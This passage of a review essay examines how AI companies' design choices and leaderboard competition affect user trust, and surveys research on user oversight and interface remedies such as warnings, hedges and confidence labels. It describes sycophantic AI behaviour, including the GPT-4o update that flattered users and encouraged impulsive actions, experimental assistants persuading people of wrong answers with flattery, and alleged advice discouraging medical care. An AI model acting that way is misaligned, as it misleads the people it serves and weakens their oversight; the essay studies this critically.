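*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested extensively in private.

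Choosing the best of many scores raises a company's rank even if all the versions are equally good. If each version's score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above the true value by luck. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, which can move a model up several places among closely matched models. This luck misleads people who read the ranking, but it doesn't change the product. If the versions really differ, the company also learns which one voters like best, so private testing becomes a way to fit the model to voters' tastes, including their taste in style.

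Access to past votes and prompts also helps. In a training experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained without arena data had a win rate of 23.5% on a test built from arena prompts. When arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the win rate rose to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data. The experiment does not show whether the improvement came from better content, more popular formatting or familiarity with the kinds of questions people ask there. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

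Llama 4 is the clearest case of deliberate tuning. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard, customised to appeal to voters, and released a different version. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the public can use the version that was ranked. The case is good evidence that a company shaped a model's manner to win votes, but it reveals little about trust in Meta's products because Meta did not release the customised model.

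### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please users. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

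Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and a small trial, in which users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and went with the users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after finding that the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

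This is the best available evidence for the third claim, because OpenAI released the update on the strength of user approval, despite the doubts of people whose job was to judge the model. But the sycophancy was so obvious that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Milder sycophancy might not have provoked the same response, because people are unlikely to complain about flattery that they mistake for fairness. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called sycophantic models "objective".

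OpenAI has an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, and nobody outside the company can fully check its account. Still, parts of the account are embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more believable. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Personality as a product feature

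OpenAI describes the April update as one of five major updates to GPT-4o within a year that focused on personality and helpfulness. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it." It said one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o shows that a model's manner can matter commercially. According to Caoui, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after releasing GPT-5 because users still preferred the older model's style, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI later advertised GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default and more conversational" and let users adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. Anthropic has said that each Claude model has its own character and that some users find older models more compelling than their more capable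 successors.

None of this shows that users believed GPT-4o's answers more than GPT-5's. People may miss a familiar writing partner or companion while knowing that it makes mistakes. The people who protest are also not a random sample of users, and a company might restore a model for a small group that cares a lot.

Caoui's estimates suggest why companies would offer settings instead of one ideal personality. People largely agree about ability but differ a lot about style. On average, voters slightly prefer answers with emoji, but the spread of the estimates implies that about 47% would prefer none. Roughly a quarter would prefer a shorter answer. Settings let one company serve people with different tastes, and they also let users turn warmth down. They don't help users who never change them, so the default matters more.

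There is less evidence about visual cues. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025) argues that market pressure leads companies to build signs of thought and authority into their interfaces, such as buttons labelled "Think" or "Reason" and Meta AI's glowing animation. The paper interprets screenshots and did not test users or interview designers, so it can show that these features exist but not why companies added them or how they affect trust. It also claims that an answer is complete before it starts to appear on the screen. Screenshots cannot show this, and language models normally produce text piece by piece, so a gradual display may reflect how the answer is generated.

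### What technology workers say

Interviews might reveal what designers intend. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Google researchers Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts.

Participants saw both appeal and danger in human-like design. One product manager thought it made users feel more connected to the product. A content manager said fluent, person-like answers made errors harder to notice, because a reader thinks "okay that's a good answer" and moves on. An engineer who knew how often models make mistakes still used a programming forum for almost all debugging. Others worried that children may be quicker to see a machine as something like a person.

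Few had any rules to follow. Engineers said they could not easily write guidelines for human-like AI when nobody could define "human-like". If that was typical, human-like features may have reached products because no one was responsible for asking how they affected trust, rather than because anyone had decided to raise it.

The groups met in late 2023, and practices may have changed a lot since then. Only four participants had worked on training models, and five worked for organisations with their own generative AI products. Confidentiality agreements also kept participants from discussing particular product decisions. The study therefore shows what people in the industry feared, but very little about how the leading companies decide what to build.

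### Competition on other things

Companies also compete in ways that are unrelated to trust cues, or that should give users better reasons to trust their models. Caoui estimates that ability explains most of the gain, and companies publicise benchmark results as well as arena ranks. A model that falls far enough behind in ability will lose users no matter how pleasant it is.

Price probably constrains AI companies less in the consumer market. Caoui cites a report that only about 5% of ChatGPT users pay for a subscription, and the main assistants are free for everyone else. Differences in quality and style should therefore matter more. Business customers do pay, but price isn't the only factor in their choices. Caoui cites research by Nagle and Yue on a marketplace for AI models, where customers kept choosing proprietary models even when openly available ones were cheaper and performed better.

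Some investment in presentation helps users directly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to good sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers. A company that adds such links may both attract users and improve their judgement. A table that makes two options easier to compare could do the same. Popularity is not evidence that a feature is informative, so each feature has to be tested.

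Style is also easy to copy, which limits what a company can gain from it. If one assistant wins users by sounding friendlier, its rivals can retrain their models to match it, and the advantage disappears. If friendliness makes people accept more answers, this competition would raise trust across the whole market without helping anyone choose the more accurate product. Formatting and upbeat language generally increased between 2024 and 2025, as we would expect from such competition, but the same increase would occur if developers had each learned separately that users find these things helpful.

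### Winning users and intending to mislead them

Evidence that a cue wins users does not show that a company wants to inflate their trust, though it is often read that way. Showing intent would take something like an internal document that recommends a feature because it makes people question answers less, or proof that a company released a feature after finding that it made users accept more errors. No such evidence has appeared in the companies' published statements or in the research on their models, but this is only weak reassurance because most of the relevant documents are private.

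The public record shows companies deliberately trying to be liked. Meta customised a model for voters, and OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.1 warmer. OpenAI also knew that personality affects trust, because it had written about the effect. This does not show that either company wanted users to accept wrong answers, which can drive customers away and expose a company to lawsuits.

Much of what researchers have found could arise without companies intending it, because reward models can accidentally learn to favor formatting, confident wording or sycophancy. Companies could also easily miss these effects with the measurements they are known to use. OpenAI's pre-release trials record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. None of these measures how many wrong answers people accept, so a company that relied on them could increase overreliance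 and notice only that its users were pleased.

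## What this does to checking by ordinary users

Ordinary users oversee AI assistants, mostly without thinking of it as oversight. They rate answers, notice errors, open sources to check answers, report faults to the company, or switch to another product. Companies and researchers also test assistants, but usually only the user sees a particular answer before someone acts on it.

Inflated trust could weaken the checks that users provide. A user who expects an answer to be right has less reason to look for errors or open a source. A user who misses an error cannot report it or switch assistants because of it, and may even give the wrong answer a thumbs-up. There is good evidence that people are bad at noticing an assistant's errors without help, but much less evidence that presentation makes them check less.

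### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Users would stop trusting assistants too much if experience taught them which ones to believe. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants discussed five questions with an adviser, which was right or wrong in the first four discussions and always disagreed with them on the fifth question. Some groups learned the correct answer after every discussion, while others never did.

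The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, which was either the one they had been least sure of or one they had answered correctly and confidently.

| Fifth question | Form of advice | Earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sure | Conversation | All right | 95% | 90% |
| Least sure | Conversation | Half right | 80% | 88% |
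| Least sure | Conversation | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confidently right | Conversation | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Confidently right | Conversation | All wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Confidently right | Answer only | All right | 25% | 19% |
| Confidently right | Answer only | All wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much more on an adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The 48% reliance on the adviser that had been wrong, compared with 38% on the one that had been right, could easily be due to chance because each group had only about 50 people.

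When participants had been confidently right, every adviser argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, including those with a perfect record. Participants had learned from feedback to believe a good adviser, and 67% of them then gave up a correct answer on its advice.

People without feedback caught some errors. During the four earlier discussions in the third experiment, the assistant changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet a run of wrong arguments did not make them rely on it less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, noticing an error is not enough to make someone report a fault or switch products.

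Trust also seemed to start high and fall, instead of building up. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, an assistant built on GPT-5 won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. By the fifth question, that share had risen only to 90% for an assistant with a perfect record, and had fallen to 55% for one that had been right half the time.

Across all five questions in the same experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the assistant 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and they defended answers the researchers had assigned to them. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the assistant's. About half of the people with a human adviser thought the adviser was an AI, and they followed its advice about as often as those who thought it was a person. This suggests that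 the assistant's advantage came more from what it wrote than from trust in AI in general.

Static advice, which gave an answer without reasons, persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, while conversation persuaded 42%. But the adviser's record had a similar effect on both. Conversation made people more willing to accept advice but did not clearly help them learn whose advice was good.

Flattery was more strongly associated with persuasion than any other tactic the researchers coded. When an assistant flattered someone in its first message, the odds that the person came to agree with its answer were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how much they initially disagreed. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and assistants may flatter people who already seem receptive. Persuasion also doesn't require flattery, since GPT-5 used it in 8% of conversations, compared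 with 40% for the older GPT-4.5, and still persuaded most people.

People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were also no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

The experiments probably overstate how persuasive ordinary mistakes are, because the researchers told the models to argue for wrong answers as effectively as possible. Participants also earned nothing for being correct, and all five discussions happened in one sitting. Months of use could teach people more, if they find out when the assistant was wrong.

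### Questions that never get marked

In daily life, users often don't find out whether an assistant's answer was right. Jones and colleagues give several reasons. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to notice an error. The consequences of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. They also have many causes, so someone who follows an assistant's advice on a job application and gets no interview cannot tell whether the advice was at fault. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never get a clear answer.

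Users often can't tell when an assistant is wrong, but they notice when code fails to run or a recipe doesn't work. They will therefore probably judge assistants more accurately on tasks like these than on medical or legal questions, where errors can do more harm.

Being confident in an answer gives people only limited protection against false claims. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% sure of their answer were harder to persuade of something false than of something true, by about 17 percentage points. At 50% confidence, the difference was about 1 point. People were at least 90% confident in only a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

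### Confidence in wrong advice

An assistant's wrong answer can also leave people more confident than they would have been without help. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. Those who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

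Average confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% among those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without it. They solved 71% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from roughly 20 points to 26, less than the 12-point rise in confidence.

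In Shaw and Nave's study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following them. But participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so following the chatbot could have affected their ratings.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

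In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. Among people who earned nothing for accuracy, AI access lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that recorded confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The average of 30 includes people who had declined to answer and presumably felt unsure. But they accounted for only 17% of responses in that experiment, so even if they all reported zero confidence, the others would have averaged only about 36.

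Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and an assistant usually knows more about films than most people. Following it was arguably reasonable, even though the researchers had set it up to give mostly wrong answers. The experiments don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as often with an AI that is usually right, or whether its accuracy would make the habit harmless.

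The result still matters for oversight, because admitting ignorance often prompts people to look further. When the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, as AI summaries do in search engines, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Gaining or losing ten cents per answer raised the share declined only to 7%, but doubled the share answered correctly from 7% to 14%.

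Both papers measured the effect of having AI advice, and neither varied how the advice looked or sounded. They show how easily people become confident in a wrong answer, but not how much presentation contributes.

### Opening the sources

Surveys suggest that many people check AI search answers at least sometimes. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries. Among those who had seen such an answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

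Browsing records show that people rarely click the links in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses records from 900 American adults who agreed to have their browsing tracked in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked ordinary search results in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. However, summaries appear more often for questions and long searches, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

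One source counts people and the other counts visits, but they are still hard to reconcile. If a third of users had clicked on even one summary in ten, and searched as much as everyone else, the overall click rate would have been above 3%. People probably overestimate how often they click. But an unopened link is not always a failure of oversight, because some searches are trivial and some people check elsewhere.

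The survey also suggests that trust may not stop people from checking. Of those who trusted AI search answers, 46% said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. In the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, however, trust was lower among people who checked more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more rather than to verify, or may come to trust the answers after finding that the sources agree. People who distrust the answers may also skip them altogether.

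Users can't detect some errors, such as a positive summary of a lukewarm review, without opening the source. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* covers a study in which language models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of their summaries. In a test with 70 people, those who read summaries said they would buy the product about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

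### Ratings that reward the wrong answers

Ratings affect later models more directly than any other form of user oversight, because companies use them in training. They are useful only if people rate better answers higher.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this fails in some personal conversations. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic. They used an AI system to scan 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the conversation might distort a user's beliefs or where the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

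In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted what they had done, such as sending a message Claude had written for them, and one wrote, "it wasn't me". A rating given straight after an answer cannot reflect that regret.

These ratings do not show that users trusted false statements, since people may like being told what to do. Users who rate conversations are also self-selected. But the result is consistent with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated sycophantic replies as better, and with OpenAI's account of how thumbs-up data contributed to a sycophantic update.

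User ratings could steer training away from accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to every answer they accept, and accept answers at the rates estimated in the warm-chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues. A neutral assistant that is right 80% of the time would get a thumbs-up for 67% of its answers. Halving its error rate would raise this to 71%, while making it warm without improving its accuracy would raise it to about 79%. A company that trained only on these ratings would gain nearly three times as much from warmth as from halving the errors. The acceptance rates are uncertain, and companies also use other measures, including accuracy tests.

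### Fault reports and switching

Nobody appears to have measured whether cues that raise trust make people report fewer errors or stay with a worse assistant. Both effects seem likely, because people can act only on the errors they find.

Suppose someone asks two assistants 200 questions each. One gets 5% of answers wrong and the other 10%. If the user finds one in ten of the errors, they will on average find one from the better assistant and two from the worse. With numbers this small, there is a 39% chance that they will find at least as many errors from the better assistant as from the worse one. If greater trust halves the share of errors they find, that chance rises to 53%. The user would then learn very little about accuracy from their own experience, and might reasonably choose by manner or price instead.

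Even a user who discovers errors may not be able to explain them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had learned that an assistant was wrong four times in a row thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). It had in fact been instructed to mislead them. A company could still learn from such a user's report that something was wrong, but not what kind of problem it was.

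### From presentation to lost checking

Evidence is missing for the full sequence, in which a cue leads users to check less and they then miss more errors. In the experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, neither a warm tone nor added explanations significantly reduced checking.

The closest evidence from everyday use is Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced something that looked like a finished product, such as a document or an app. Users in these conversations gave more detailed instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

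Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no further checking. It also suggests that facts may matter less in designing an app than in writing a legal analysis, and that users may check the work outside the recorded conversation by testing the app or showing the document to a colleague. Because the conversations differ in task as well as polish, they cannot show that polish reduced checking.

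| Form of oversight | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | Explanations, and possibly a warm tone, raise acceptance of wrong answers | Users notice fewer errors over months of use |
| Checking sources | No significant effect of warmth or explanations; slightly less questioning of finished-looking work | Polish causes people to check less |
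| Reporting faults | No direct evidence | People who notice fewer errors report fewer |
| Switching product | Feedback on errors lowers reliance on a bad adviser | Inflated trust keeps people with a less accurate product |
| Rating answers | People rate sycophantic replies higher, and some risky conversations get more thumbs-up | Inflated trust leads to ratings that make later models less accurate |

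Real cases cannot fill these gaps. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot repeatedly called his symptoms harmless, discouraged him from seeing a doctor and supported his decision to stay at home, although people around him urged him to go to hospital. His condition worsened over several weeks, and in July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

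Yarza Navarro-Schär treats the case as an example of trusting AI too much, but the account rests on allegations. Even if they are all true, they don't show whether design played a part. The pastor might have stayed at home anyway, or believed the same advice from a colder assistant or a plain website. The case does illustrate how feedback can come too late, since the first clear sign that such advice is wrong may be an emergency.

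### Distrust and its costs

Even so, users do not believe everything they read. In the Reuters Institute survey *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots. People who clicked through from a chatbot to a news source were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

But much of this distrust comes from people who don't use the products. Some 44% of chatbot users trusted chatbot news, compared with 17% of non-users. People who avoid chatbots are protected from chatbot errors, but they also can't check the answers or report faults. The survey cannot show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or trusting them makes people more likely to use them.

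Users can also learn to spot a chatbot's wrong answers. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for everyone else. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%). Discriminability, d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but payment alone had a modest effect in the film experiments, which suggests that feedback caused much of the improvement.

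When an assistant is usually right, people in a hurry will make more mistakes if they refuse to believe it than if they believe everything it writes. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, they solved 33% without the chatbot. Those who used it regularly solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

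## Interface changes meant to correct trust

Feedback can help people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, but an assistant can rarely provide it, because if it could detect its wrong answers, it could correct them. Designers have instead tried adding warnings, expressions of doubt, coloured text, confidence scores, alternative answers or evidence, or making users think before they see the answer.

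A good remedy reduces acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Many of the remedies tested so far make people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike, and several make them like the assistant less. The clearest successes come from experiments where researchers made sure the signs of doubt were accurate.

### General warnings

The simplest remedy is a fixed disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes. In an online experiment in Germany, published in 2026, 508 adults read a chat in which an invented chatbot, ChatAI, gave correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also saw a notice that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and might be poor. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made ChatAI seem slightly less objective, but the difference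 was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

About 55% of participants failed a question about what they had been told about the data sources. Excluding these participants did not change the results, so inattention is not the whole explanation. Because ChatAI was right, the experiment could not show whether a notice protects people from wrong answers.

In a second experiment by the same team, 1,059 adults read the sunscreen text either as a chat that unfolded gradually or all at once under headings. They rated the source as more objective and more trustworthy in the chat format. The chat format raised perceived objectivity about twice as much as the notice had lowered it (standardised effects of .19 and −.09). This rough comparison suggests that a disclaimer in a chat window may be too weak to offset the effect of the chat format.

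More explicit warnings can change what people think of an assistant without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) assigned 2,610 people to a sycophantic chatbot with one of three banners or none. A banner saying only that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. Banners that disclosed the sycophancy made the chatbot seem less objective, and the most explicit one also slightly lowered ratings of its answers (by 0.14 standard deviations). But people felt just as understood and cared for, and the banners had little effect on how far they took its advice.

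*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a general warning. The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans or sweets to count. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice on the logic questions so that half of it was wrong. Depending on the group, the advice came plain, with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

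The table covers the logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last two rows, discriminability and response bias, are calculated from the paper's rates.

| | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlighting | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
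| Response bias, c | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Only the reminder significantly improved how well people distinguished right advice from wrong (p = .04). People who saw it accepted less wrong advice and, if anything, more right advice. People given the other two remedies accepted less of both.

The result is fragile because each group contributed only about 170 judgements, the researchers tested several remedies, and the reminder did not significantly improve discrimination on the jars. No remedy significantly improved people's final accuracy. But Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a similar reminder reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. Given the null result from Germany, a reminder to check may work better than a statement about data sources because it tells people what to do, though no experiment here compares the two directly.

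### Doubt in words

A statement of doubt can vary between answers, so it can give users information that a fixed warning can't. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an influential early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer unaided. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

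In one experiment, two groups saw an AI hedge half of its answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People without the AI answered 74.2% of questions correctly, at least as well as any group with it, which may be partly because the AI was often wrong.

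The next table separates right answers from wrong ones, using estimates from an exploratory analysis in the paper. The last two rows are again calculated from those estimates.

| | No hedges in the group | First-person group: unhedged answers | First-person group: hedged answers | Impersonal group: unhedged answers | Impersonal group: hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 88.5% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
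| Wrong answers accepted | 67.0% | 56.4% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.76 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| Response bias, c | −0.82 | −0.79 | −0.59 | −1.04 | −0.50 |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have indicated which answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge made people accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, with almost no change in d′. But this group was also better at judging the unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge. Seeing the assistant admit doubt on some questions may have made people more cautious about all of them. They could turn that caution into better judgement because they could look things up, and they more often reported doing their own search when the answer was hedged (34% compared with 23%).

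At these rates, putting a first-person hedge on a randomly chosen answer improves people's accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. When the AI is right more often than that, the hedge leads people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. An accurate assistant therefore needs to hedge mostly on its wrong answers. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated wording that matched a model's probabilities, people became better at judging its answers.

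Models may not choose words that convey their uncertainty accurately. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 language models what probability they attached to 11 expressions such as "likely" and "possible". The models tended to give higher numbers than people do. If a model also uses that scale to choose its words, readers will take its "likely" to mean a lower probability than the model estimated. The models also converted words to numbers and back again, and for a few of them the match was no better than chance.

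### Marking doubtful text

Colour can show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs by their ratio of cargo space to length. An AI search tool built on GPT-3 supplied the measurements. For one group, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model gave that number a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. Another group saw only the red marks, and a third saw no colour.

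The first two comparisons were easy for the model. On the third, its first answer often contained a wrong measurement, and only 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups, so the colours did no visible harm when the model was right.

The colour marks worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people who began by asking the tool for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colour followed up on the misleading question, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not see colour.

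Asking again helped because Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last comparison, so a second query usually returned the right number. They had also chosen an error that the model was unsure about. With an ordinary assistant, a confident error gets no red mark, and asking again may produce the same error. The experiment is good evidence that people act on clear and accurate warnings, but little evidence of how often an assistant could supply them.

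In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting based on the same kind of probability had a much smaller effect. One likely reason is that a car's cargo space is a single number, so a low probability for that number indicates uncertainty about the fact. In an argument about a logic puzzle, a word can have a low probability because several other words would fit equally well. The conclusion can also be wrong even when each word is probable. Spatharioti and colleagues mention a study of programmers in which highlighting the code most likely to need editing worked better than highlighting the code to which the model gave the lowest probability.

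*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on where to show uncertainty, found that marking single tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors. People may read the unmarked text as approved. Marking doubtful relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its statements of uncertainty.

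### Confidence labels and percentages

An assistant can also give a single confidence rating for the whole answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles. After each attempt, a simulated AI recommended an answer, with its confidence given as high, moderate or slight. The recommendations were right half the time.

On eight puzzles, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice came with low confidence. On seven others, the researchers reversed the pairing. Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles and by 2 on the seven. People were especially likely to reject right advice when it came with low confidence.

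The two sets of labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call well calibrated and miscalibrated, differ more than those terms suggest. Even a well-calibrated model is wrong on about 30% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. In this experiment, the matched labels identified every right and wrong answer, and the reversed labels were misleading every time. A real assistant's labels would fall in between. Because every participant saw confidence labels on every puzzle, the 20 points include the benefit of the advice itself and don't show how much the labels added.

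*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested more realistic errors, with confidence stated as percentages instead of words. In the first of two experiments, 126 people guessed which city a photo showed and could revise their guess after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

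| Average stated confidence | AI suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI | People who judged its confidence correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | not comparable |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of ten points in either direction removed nearly half of the benefit, and roughly three quarters of the people affected did not notice it. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

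In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected its correct advice more often, so their results did not improve significantly. It would make more sense to correct the confidence scores before showing them. For example, a developer who knows that a model's scores run ten points too high can subtract ten.

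### Several answers at once

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A chatbot normally shows only one of these answers, which hides how much they vary. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 students and recent graduates each saw every version of an interface that showed either one GPT-4 answer to a question or ten at once, sometimes with the similarities highlighted.

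The study found no significant effect on trust or on how human-like the model seemed, but it was too small to detect any but large effects. In interviews, some participants said they took agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy, which is a sensible use of the display. But one participant thought that answers with differing facts showed how knowledgeable the model was, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

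Agreement between answers can also mislead. One question was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. Of the ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira, who cannot have an elder brother because she is the oldest child in her family. The right answer is Clarissa. Several of the eight later contradict themselves, which would warn a careful reader, but a reader who just chose the most common answer would be wrong. Showing several answers reveals errors that vary between attempts, but it makes an error that the model repeats look better supported.

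### Evidence instead of explanations

The remedies described so far tell users how doubtful an answer is. Others give users material to check the answer, such as the links to good sources in the later experiment by Kim and colleagues or the arguments for and against the answer in the study by Palod and colleagues. But users who are given links still have to find the relevant passage themselves.

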